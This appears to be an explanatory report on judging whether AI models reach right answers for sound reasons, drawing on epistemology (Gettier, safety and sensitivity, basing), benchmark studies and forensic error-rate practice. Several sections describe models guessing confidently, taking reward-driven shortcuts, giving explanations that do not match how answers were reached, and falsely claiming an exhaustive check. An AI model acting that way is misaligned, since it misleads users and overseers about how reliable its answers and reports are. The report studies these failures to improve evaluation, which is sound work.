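# Grading whether an AI reached a true answer for sound reasons

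## What is a true answer reached by luck?

A belief or an answer is true by luck when it is true but the way it was reached did not make it likely to be true. In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, this is called epistemic luck. For example, a pupil who guesses correctly on a multiple-choice test gets the same mark as one who worked the problem out. Developers often test artificial intelligence (AI) systems by answer-only grading, which scores a response solely by whether its final answer matches a reference answer and so cannot distinguish sound reasoning from luck.

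The AI systems in this report are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many can also search the web and read the results. A model often writes a reasoning trace, text that sets out steps towards its answer, before or alongside the answer itself. Because nobody has time to read thousands of these traces, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output.

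Suppose someone asks a model when Kestrel Bridge opened in the town of Aldermoor (both invented). The model finds a page about a different Kestrel Bridge, in Penholt, misses the difference, and answers 1931, the year given on the page. The answer is correct because both bridges happened to open that year. The reasoning trace reads well because it names the bridge, cites a page and accurately reports the year on that page. A grader who checks only the answer would give it full marks.

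Small changes to the story produce the other combinations of right or wrong answer with sound or unsound reasoning.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The model reads the Aldermoor council's page about its own bridge and answers 1931. | Lucky success: the model reads the Penholt page and answers 1931. |
| Wrong answer | Unlucky failure: the only source the model can find is a newspaper of December 1930, which announces the opening for the 30th. The model answers 1930. Ice had delayed the ceremony until January. | The model reads a page about a third Kestrel Bridge, which opened in 1954, and answers 1954. |

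A lucky success is a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, and an unlucky failure is a wrong answer reached by reasoning that was sound on the evidence available. Answer-only grading rewards the Penholt mix-up and penalises the sensible use of the newspaper. If developers train the next model on those marks, they reinforce unsound reasoning.

### Gettier's cases

Much twentieth-century work on knowledge started from the definition that a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) used two made-up stories to show that these conditions are not enough.

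In one story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is true and he had good grounds for it, but it was not knowledge. In the other story, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is and picked Barcelona at random. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's conclusion is true.

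Both stories depend on two assumptions that Gettier states at the outset. A person can be justified in believing something false, and a person who is justified in believing something is also justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from it. Together, these assumptions allow someone to reach a true belief by luck, through correct deduction from a justified but false one. The idea long predates 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* traces one such case to the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who around the year 770 described people who see a mirage, walk towards it, and find real water there under a rock.

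The Penholt page corresponds to the president's assurance. The model infers a true year from the false proposition that the page describes the Aldermoor bridge. Smith was not careless, whereas the model overlooked the name of a town. The word "unsound" applies to both because it describes the reasoning and does not assign blame.

An obvious fix is to require that the reasoning behind a conclusion contain no falsehood. This rule handles both of Gettier's stories and the bridge example, and it is a reasonable place for a grader to start. But it rejects some sound reasoning and accepts some lucky answers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives an example of each. In the first, Smith is drinking espresso with Brown in a Barcelona café while still wrongly believing that Jones owns a Ford. He now has an independent and accurate reason for his either-or belief, so the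 false one does no harm. Similarly, a model that misreads one source but reads another correctly may still have a sound reason for the year it gives. In the second example, which comes from Brian Skyrms, Pete strikes a match, believing it will light because that brand has never failed him. The match is defective and friction could not have lit it, but a freak burst of radiation does. Pete's evidence contained no falsehood, but he was still right by luck.

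Gettier wrote about people, who have beliefs, but it is disputed whether language models have any. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes their outputs as continuations of text that are often correct but come from a system that does not form beliefs or weigh evidence. A grader does not need to settle this dispute. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes assessing a model's output as a claim to knowledge without attributing mental states to the model. It gives the example of a model that tells a customer the package will arrive on Tuesday without access to any tracking data. That statement lacks support whatever goes on inside the model, and it would still lack support if the package arrived on Tuesday.

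### Harmless luck, safety and sensitivity

People often find things out partly by luck, and most of that luck doesn't undermine knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the philosopher Mylan Engel in which a bank robber's mask slips and the teller sees that the robber is the bank's president. The teller was lucky to see the robber's face, but still knows who the robber is. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, calls this evidential luck, meaning that chance supplied the evidence but, given that evidence, it was no accident that the belief was true. Veritic luck, in which the belief is true by accident, does undermine knowledge. A model that stumbles on the right council minutes deep in its search results has had evidential luck and deserves full credit, whereas the model with the Penholt page has had veritic luck.

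To say what "accident" means, Pritchard starts from luck in general. An event is lucky if it happens but would have failed to happen in many situations that differ only slightly from the real one (close possible worlds). Two events can be equally improbable and still differ in how much would have to change for them to happen. A lottery ticket and a bet on Pritchard himself to take Olympic gold in the 100 metres might have the same odds, but the ticket would win if a few balls fell differently, while far more would have to change for Pritchard to win the sprint. To judge how lucky a true belief is, Pritchard holds fixed the basis on which the person formed it and asks how much else would have to change for that basis to lead to a false belief. The smaller the change, the luckier the true belief.

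Two conditions are meant to rule out true answers reached by luck. An answer is *safe* if the same method would not easily have given a false one, and *sensitive* if it would have changed had the fact been different. Pritchard applies both to a farmer who sees a hairy dog, mistakes it for a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. The belief is true because a real sheep is standing out of sight behind the dog. It is unsafe because the sheep could easily have wandered off, and insensitive because the farmer would still have believed it even if there had been no sheep.

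The Penholt answer fails in the same way. The model would still have answered 1931 if the Aldermoor bridge had opened in 1934, so the answer is insensitive. Safety is harder to judge. The year a bridge opened is a settled fact, and a test of only how easily "1931" could have been false might pass the answer for that reason alone. Pritchard therefore counts every false belief that the same basis would produce, including beliefs about other matters. His example is someone who settles a mathematical question by tossing a coin. A true mathematical statement could not have been false, but the coin could easily have led the person to believe a different statement that was false. Likewise, the model relying on the Penholt page would give false answers if asked how long the Aldermoor bridge is or who designed it.

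Pritchard's discussion of lotteries suggests that graders should be wary of success rates. Someone who believes their ticket has lost only because the odds are long is almost certainly right, but does not know that it has lost. Someone who reads the result in a reliable newspaper does know, even if a misprint is more likely than a win. The first belief is unsafe because little would have had to change for the ticket to win. Similarly, a model that always answered "no" when asked whether an obscure bridge had won a national prize would be right nearly every time without checking any of the bridges.

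Both conditions have problems. Most epistemologists today reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One problem is that it rules out some ordinary predictions as knowledge. A golf fan knows that the seventy-two players in a tournament will not all make a hole-in-one at the same hole, but would believe this even if they were about to do it. Safety handles this case better because such a result is a remote possibility, but it is vague about which situations count as close. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of safety, thinks nobody can settle which cases are similar enough without relying on prior judgements about who knows what. Defenders also differ on how much error to allow. Williamson allows none in any close case, while Pritchard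 tolerates a few errors in the less close ones.

The objection to sensitivity matters less for grading than for a theory of knowledge, because a grader can use sensitivity and safety as diagnostic questions, each with practical tests, without treating failure on either as final. The vagueness of safety is harder to dismiss, because the verdict will partly depend on which neighbouring cases someone chooses.

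### Having a reason and answering because of it

A model may read the right page and still not base its answer on it. Suppose the model has just read the Aldermoor council's page, but it had already learned the year 1931 in training and would have given that answer whatever the page contained. The trace cites the page, which is accurate and supports the answer but did not influence it.

Turri gives a courtroom example in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*. Two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, follow the same trial closely and so have the same good evidence that Mr Mansour is guilty, which he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty. Both jurors have propositional justification, meaning that a good reason is available to them, but only Miss Knowit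 has doxastic justification, meaning that she holds the belief in the proper way. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it.

Philosophers disagree about what that link consists of. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the most common view, which is that the reason must cause the belief or keep it in place. But not every cause is enough. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, someone sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea, scalds their leg, and comes to believe that the leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but isn't a reason for it. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) summarises a rival view, that a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief when they lose the reason.

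The rival view can be pictured as a test in which we remove the page and see whether the answer stays the same. This test can miss the page's influence when two reasons would each have been enough. A model that both remembers 1931 and reads it on the page may still answer 1931 without the page, even though the page contributed to its answer when it was there.

In practice, an AI does seem to succeed at times for reasons other than the ones it states. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had a language model tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and explain each time why its change should help. The changes succeeded 72% of the time, but the explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. On one test program, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which are failed look-ups in the processor's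 fast memory. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, and the miss rate hardly moved. In a second task, choosing training settings for a machine-learning system, the pattern reversed, with 90% of explanations correct and 60% of actions successful.

Chacón Sartori calls the compiler result epistemic luck, which may be too strong. A success rate of 72% suggests a fairly dependable method, and Chacón Sartori conjectures that the model picked the changes using rules of thumb absorbed in training. If so, the model was not especially lucky, but its explanation did not describe how it chose the changes. The figures are also rough, since the test of an explanation was whether the predicted measurement moved, and Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points.

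### The three parts of sound reasoning

Reasoning is sound when its inputs are accurate, its steps support the answer, and it actually produced the answer. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

The Penholt answer and Smith's belief about the coins both fail because of their inputs. This test would work less neatly if the council's own page contained a misprint that no reader could have detected. A right answer reached from that page would be a lucky success, because the input was inaccurate. A wrong answer would be an unlucky failure, because the model did as well as the evidence allowed.

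Support can fail even when every input is true. Suppose the model correctly reads that the mayor who opened the Aldermoor bridge took office in 1931, and concludes that the bridge opened in 1931. Mayors stay in office for years, so the fact barely supports the conclusion. Turri uses cases like this to argue against the view that a belief is justified whenever it rests on good reasons. Two of his characters know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both conclude from this that the Spurs will win, but one uses a rule of inference that would allow any conclusion. His belief is unjustified even though his premises and conclusion are right.

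The last part, that the reasoning produced the answer, is the easiest to leave out, because a response with accurate inputs and good steps looks complete. Ernest Sosa's archery comparison, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why it is needed. An archer shoots with skill, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the target. The shot was skilful, but the skill does not explain why it hit. Sosa calls a shot "apt" only when the skill explains the success, and he identifies knowledge with apt belief.

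An answer can meet all three requirements and still be unsafe. Suppose Henry drives through a county full of barn façades, happens to look at the one real barn, and believes that it is a barn. Similarly, suppose a search returns ten pages about ten different Kestrel Bridges, and a model opens the Aldermoor page by chance, without checking the town. The page is accurate, it supports 1931, and it produced the answer. Pritchard calls this environmental luck, as distinct from the luck in cases like the farmer's, where something comes between the belief and the fact. He holds that environmental luck still rules out knowledge, though he grants that the success owes more to the person's own ability than the farmer's did. Sosa accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn. Either way, a grader who reads only the model's response will find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is the nine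 other pages that the model could have opened.

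## How often does answer-only grading credit unsound reasoning?

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions without guessing, and guesses the other 40. If each question has four options, about 10 of the guesses will be right, so the model scores about 70 and one in seven of its credited answers is a lucky guess. This share is higher for weaker models. A model that can answer only 20 of the questions without guessing will get about 20 of the other 80 right, so lucky guesses make up half of its score of about 40. For a model that can answer 90, the share is under 3%.

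A grader who sees only the score can try to estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. Blind guessing among four options produces about three wrong answers for each right one, so 30 wrong answers suggest about 10 lucky ones. But a model that can rule out two of the options will guess right half the time, and then 30 wrong answers suggest about 30 lucky ones. A model may also get a question wrong without guessing, because it learned something false in training. The grader cannot tell these cases apart from the score alone. Questions without options are harder to get right by blind guessing, but a model that knows a bridge opened in the early 1930s still has perhaps one chance in five of naming the right year.

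### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Answer-only grading rewards guessing. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

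Their remedy is to state in the question what a wrong answer costs. The instructions set a confidence threshold *t* and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

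OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two rows below show those results with the penalties applied.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

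On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, but with either penalty it is far behind. Neither model was told about a penalty before answering, so the last two rows don't show what the models would have done if they had been.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule each time. The models withheld more answers as the rule's threshold for answering rose. At the two higher thresholds, though, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to everything.

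The group also had each model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two attempts disagreed. This cut errors, but under ordinary scoring it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the method. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score.

Penalties of this kind discourage a model from guessing when its confidence is low. They do nothing about the model that read the Penholt page, which might well be 95% confident and would then earn the full point at every threshold.

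### Shortcuts in hard science problems

Someone has to read the solutions to find unsound reasoning behind confident answers. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, audited 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from science contests, specialist benchmarks and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions across many subjects. The researchers looked for what they call solution hacking, in which the answer is right but a search, a guess or a remembered result replaces the step that the problem tests.

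One physics problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length. The model got stuck on the tension in the rope, recalled that the answer is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. Its answer was correct, but it skipped the point of the problem, which was to derive the shape from the law of elasticity.

A panel of three judge models voted on each solution without seeing the reference answer, and no model voted on its own work. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field had separately labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they had passed. A later section explains how to correct the rates for these errors.

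The panel judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of a model's correct answers were shortcuts, depending on the model. GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers included as a weak comparison, had the highest rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest. The voting rule probably lowered Gemini's rate. Gemini was one of the three judges, so only the other two voted on its solutions, and both had to agree to flag one. For models outside the panel, two votes out of three were enough. Among those models, Kimi-K3 had the lowest rate, at 11.0%.

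Ren and colleagues then adjust each model's accuracy by counting a question only if the answer is correct and the solution contains no shortcut. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, and 21.0% of the solutions to those questions contained a shortcut, so its adjusted accuracy is 48.1% × 0.79, or 38.0%. It had the highest unadjusted accuracy of the eleven models, but Kimi-K3 (41.7%) and Gemini (40.4%) had higher adjusted accuracy.

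Shortcuts were rare on easy problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, right or wrong, compared with 28.3% for contest problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts come from training, where developers often reward a model whenever its final answer matches the reference. Under that reward, guessing and checking is always a better strategy than giving up. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive for benchmarks, but Ren and colleagues have not tested whether it produces the shortcuts.

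Ren and colleagues also gave three of the models a set of hard problems with instructions that banned shortcuts, worded four different ways, and allowed them to reply that they could not solve a problem rigorously. The strictest wording required the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, adjusted accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts, the ban should have raised adjusted accuracy. Since it did not, they conclude that much of the lost score never reflected real ability.

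The strict wording lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from shortcut answers and 3.4 from answers that the panel counts as properly derived. It therefore also led the models to miss problems they could solve. A milder wording, which explained the grading and permitted exhaustive search where that was the proper method, lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points and raised adjusted accuracy slightly, to 35.1%. On contest mathematics, one of the bans raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so on at least some of those problems the models could produce a derivation but had not done so until the instructions required it.

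### An off-target method can still prove the answer

The 8.2% to 44.1% range includes some correct answers that were not lucky, as one of Ren and colleagues' examples shows. The problem gave a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asked for those primes. The expected solution used number theory. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers to see which were prime, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product.

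Checking that six primes multiply to the given number proves the answer, because every whole number above 1 can be split into primes in only one way. As long as the model did the arithmetic correctly, its solution therefore met all three conditions for sound reasoning. Ren and colleagues still count the search as a shortcut, objecting that it verifies only that a candidate matches the given product.

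The solution did not use the skill the problem was testing. An examiner who wants to know whether a model can do number theory therefore has good reason to withhold credit, even though the answer is enough for someone who just wants the six primes.

The audit found other unsound shortcuts. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the sulphate fits, and stopped. It never worked out the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its solution didn't rule them out. In a mathematics problem, a model claimed to have exhaustively checked that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1867, so the model can't have carried out that check correctly.

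If most shortcuts were mere guesses, shortcut solutions should be right much less often than other solutions. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that this was true of GPT-4.1, which reached the right answer in 7% of its shortcut solutions and 14% of the rest. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two rates were almost equal, at 43% and 42%. The comparison is imperfect because models may take shortcuts mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check. Still, it suggests that many of the stronger models' shortcuts were fairly dependable methods, like the rules of thumb that may have guided the model in the compiler experiment.

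A solution can also use the intended method and contain mistakes. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker, which looks for individual errors, on 226 solutions with correct answers. It found no error in 14.7% of the solutions that used shortcuts, but it flagged errors in 53.0% of those that didn't. Some of those flags will be false alarms, and some of the errors will be harmless. The share of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning could be higher or lower than the share reached by shortcuts.

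*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats unexpected methods in the opposite way. It compares a model's steps with a reference solution, but counts the whole process as correct if the model reaches the right answer by a different route. This rule would rightly accept the search for the six primes, but it would also accept lucky guesses, so the process score can't be used to detect them.

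### Flawed steps behind correct answers

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve 146 competition problems that ask for a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the solutions for reasoning errors, and different people reviewed each annotation over three rounds. The models got 117 answers right, but the annotators judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those (49.6%).

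| Source of problems | Correct answers | With sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 0 |
| High-school olympiad problems from an online dataset | 52 | 30 |

A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it, so a guess from a few examples or a slip in arithmetic was enough to fail it. A model that spots a pattern in a few cases and assumes it continues may be right by luck, or it may have decent evidence that falls short of a proof. If a model makes a slip but never uses the result, its argument is still sound, like Smith's in the Barcelona café. The 49.6% is therefore the share of correct answers that came with a solution a competition judge would accept as valid, and the other half were not necessarily lucky.

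The annotators also saw the reference solutions and the results of an automatic answer check, which could have influenced their judgments. Both models date from early 2025, so the rate may not hold for newer ones.

Guo and colleagues' figures also suggest a difference between mathematics and factual questions. None of the 58 solutions with sound reasoning was among the 29 with wrong answers. This is expected in mathematics, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. On factual questions, sound reasoning can still reach a wrong answer through bad luck, as with the wrong year taken from the newspaper of December 1930, but this rarely happens in mathematics.

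Puzzles in which a model must work out a rule fall between the two. In ConceptARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested one model on 160 of these puzzles, with three attempts at each. A judge model scored whether each reasoning trace showed an understanding of the concept, regardless of whether the final grid was right. In 38% of the 480 attempts, either the grid was right but the trace didn't show understanding, or the trace showed understanding but the grid was wrong.

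That 38% combines right answers from flawed reasoning with wrong answers despite sound understanding. Right answers from flawed reasoning could account for nearly all of it or for very little. A model that had the right rule but gave a wrong grid may also have simply slipped when filling in the squares. And because the 38% is a share of all attempts, it can't be compared directly with Guo and colleagues' figure, which is a share of correct answers.

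Two other studies of such puzzles suggest that right answers from the wrong rule are a real part of the problem. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), models wrote out the rule they were using, and people, not a judge model, classified it. Some of the models' success rested on superficial features of the grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models ten test grids for each rule instead of the usual few. The best model got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Careless errors will explain some of that gap, but a model using the wrong rule could also easily pass on one grid and fail on the next.

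### What is known about factual questions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and science, and later sections add medical answers and an AI agent that analysed particle-physics data. Ren and colleagues warn against applying their method to knowledge questions, because recall, which is a shortcut when a problem asks for a derivation, is what a knowledge question requires. An early version of their audit flagged 75.5% of solutions to knowledge questions, but that figure is weak evidence of whether the answers were well supported.

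In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) collected about 65,000 reasoning traces from six models answering multiple-choice factual questions in six languages, on subjects such as history and government. They cut the final answer off each trace and asked a judge model which option the remaining text supported. If the judge chose a different option from the model's answer, they counted the trace as failing to support that answer.

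Among correct answers, this happened in 0.6% to 2.0% of cases in English, depending on the model, and in 6.3% to 8.9% in Korean. In Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian, the rates were 0.7% to 2.7%. The Korean figures may partly reflect translation, because another model translated every non-English trace into English before the judge read it, and the researchers reported checking the translations of only 30 examples, all in Spanish.

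These rates are far lower than the ones from mathematics, but they measure much less. The judge was told to use only the question, the options and the trace, so it tested whether the stated facts supported the answer, not whether they were true. The Penholt trace would pass, because a page giving 1931 does support the answer 1931, and so would a trace that invented a source. The count also left out traces for which the judge could not settle on one option, and some of those presumably did not support the answer. The judge matched the human annotators on only 15 of the 24 traces used to check it, so it is hard to say whether the true English rate is 1% or several times that.

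*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found a much higher rate. It analysed 10,734 traces from three small models, scored the reasoning in each automatically, and counted any trace below 0.8 as flawed. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, 67.9% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning by this measure. Small models and harder questions explain some of the gap between 2% and 68%, but much of it probably comes from what each study counts as a failure. Moving the 0.8 cut-off would change the 68% figure even if the models stayed the same.

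Newer models may do better, and accuracy would not necessarily show it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, a 2026 paper, tested whether models could spot falsified definitions of technical terms. GPT-5.2 caught 96.1% of them when it reasoned at length before answering and 96.2% when it did not, so answer-only grading would have rated the two settings almost equally. But its explanations were almost always correct with the extra reasoning and contained some mistakes without it.

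None of these studies checks all three parts of sound reasoning on factual questions. Ovalle and colleagues test only for support, so their rates do not measure how often a correct factual answer is lucky.

### If the answer is right, why do the reasons matter?

Some researchers think questions about how a model reached its answer are mostly a distraction. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to dwell on why they can do it. There is a good case for this view. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, even though nobody can spell out the statistical associations it relies on. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and mathematicians could judge the proof without knowing how the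 model had found it.

This is correct wherever a check is conclusive and practical to carry out. For example, someone who confirms that the six numbers are prime and have the right product has a sound reason to accept the answer, even if the model guessed them.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replies in the same article that people need right answers for the right reasons if they are to trust these systems, and not only in fields where they can verify the results. Users often can't easily verify answers to factual questions. Unlike a developer running a benchmark, someone who asks when the Aldermoor bridge opened has no reference answer. To check the model's answer, they would have to find a page about the right bridge and notice the name of the town, which is the work they had asked the model to do.

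The user could instead rely on the model's record. If a model gets 95% of similar questions right, that is a good reason to believe its next answer, however it reached it. But the user's question may differ from the benchmark questions in a way that matters. A model that bases its answer on any page with the right bridge name will do very well on a benchmark where most of the names are unique, but badly for a user whose town shares a bridge name with three others. The user couldn't detect this problem from the benchmark score, but a grader who read the Penholt answer and opened the page would see it at once.

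Users also usually can't tell from the wording of an answer that the model was guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that leave out which person, place or thing they are about. A user might ask, for example, when Kestrel Bridge opened without naming the town. To answer, the model has to choose one of the possibilities. The answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, and in the rest the model had chosen what the user meant without being told. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The models expressed some doubt in 27.3% of the wrong answers and 16.4% of the right ones.

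## How do forensic laboratories separate method from result?

An examiner who compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print rarely finds out for certain whether the conclusion was right. A conviction doesn't settle the matter, since the jury may have convicted because of the fingerprint. The user who asks about the Aldermoor bridge is in much the same position. Forensic scientists therefore have to judge a result without knowing whether it is true. They can check how the examiner reached it and how well the method performs in tests on prints whose origin the organisers know.

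*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) separates method conformance from method performance. Method conformance is whether a result came from following the procedure that defines the method. Method performance is how well the method's results distinguish true propositions from false ones in tests on cases where the truth is known.

Test results for a method and evidence that an examiner followed it are not much use without each other. Suppose a laboratory's written method lets an examiner declare a match only after finding twelve matching features, and examiners who followed it in tests almost never declared a false match. If an examiner then declares a match on seven features, the test results don't apply to that match, because they came from a stricter method. Swofford and colleagues point out that an examiner who departs from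 the procedure may do no worse than those who follow it. But nobody has data on how often such matches are right. Conformance alone isn't enough either, because an examiner could correctly follow a procedure that consists of tossing a coin.

Swofford and colleagues would call the match on seven features correct but inappropriate if it were true. A false match on twelve features would be incorrect but appropriate, because the laboratory accepted a small risk of error when it adopted the method. These two cases resemble the lucky success and the unlucky failure, but "inappropriate" is a milder criticism than "unsound". Seven unusually clear features might be excellent evidence, in which case the examiner reasoned soundly but the laboratory can't show it.

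### Two methods that never make an error

Examiners in most of these fields can give three answers: identification (the two items have the same source), exclusion (they have different sources) or inconclusive. A false positive is an identification when the sources differ, and a false negative is an exclusion when the source is the same.

Swofford and colleagues imagine two methods. Method 1 returns "inconclusive" for every pair. Method 2 returns "identification" for every pair from the same source and "exclusion" for every other pair. Neither method produces false positives or false negatives, so both have error rates of zero, even though Method 2 is perfect and Method 1 is worthless.

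Reporting each method's error rates and how often it is inconclusive is not enough, as another pair of imaginary methods shows.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Both methods have error rates of 1%, and in a test with equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, both would be inconclusive a quarter of the time. But an inconclusive result from Method 3 is four times as common when the sources differ, so it is some evidence that they do, while an inconclusive result from Method 4 is some evidence that the source is the same. A juror who knew only the summary figures could not tell which conclusion the result supported. Swofford and colleagues therefore want laboratories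 to publish the full table for each method, with two rows for the truth and three columns for the response.

Forensic laboratories keep this table separate from measures of agreement between examiners. A laboratory can measure agreement by giving several examiners the same items, even if it doesn't know the correct answers. When examiners often disagree, the pooled results may combine the work of good and bad examiners and describe none of them accurately. Even close agreement doesn't show that the examiners are right or that they followed the procedure.

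### What counts as an error in a real test

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) fills in such a table for firearms. A gun leaves microscopic marks on the cartridge cases it fires, and examiners compare these marks to judge whether the same gun fired two cases. The researchers gave 228 examiners from American crime laboratories a total of 1,811 comparisons.

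| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 59 | 1 |
| Different guns | 5 | 323 | 572 |

Most earlier studies had used sets in which every cartridge case had a match, so an examiner could succeed by choosing the closest candidate. Guyll and colleagues included cartridge cases with no match, as happens in real investigations, so that strategy would not have worked.

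The examiners made six errors in all, but the error rate depends heavily on what one does with the 382 inconclusive results. The counts above give these rates:

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Error rate, same gun | Error rate, different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Counted as correct | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Counted as errors | 6.6% | 36.4% |
| Counted as exclusions | 6.6% | 0.6% |

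A lawyer could cite the same study to say that the examiners were wrong about pairs from different guns less than 1% of the time or more than a third of the time, depending on whether inconclusive results count as errors. Leaving out the inconclusive results also makes the examiners look better at clearing suspects than they were. When they gave a firm answer on these pairs, they were right 99% of the time, but they correctly excluded only 64% of all of them.

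Guyll and colleagues also found that an inconclusive result was some evidence that the guns were different. Examiners gave one for 35.9% of the pairs from different guns and 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun. The researchers conclude that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

### Can "inconclusive" be a mistake?

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an answer of "inconclusive" can be an error. According to Swofford and colleagues' summary of the debate, Dror and Scurich accept that some evidence is too poor to support a conclusion, but they would count "inconclusive" as an error when the evidence contains enough information. A panel of independent experts, or the majority view of examiners in a study, would decide which comparisons should be called inconclusive. Dror and Glenn Langenburg had warned a year earlier that examiners might use "inconclusive"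 to avoid difficult decisions.

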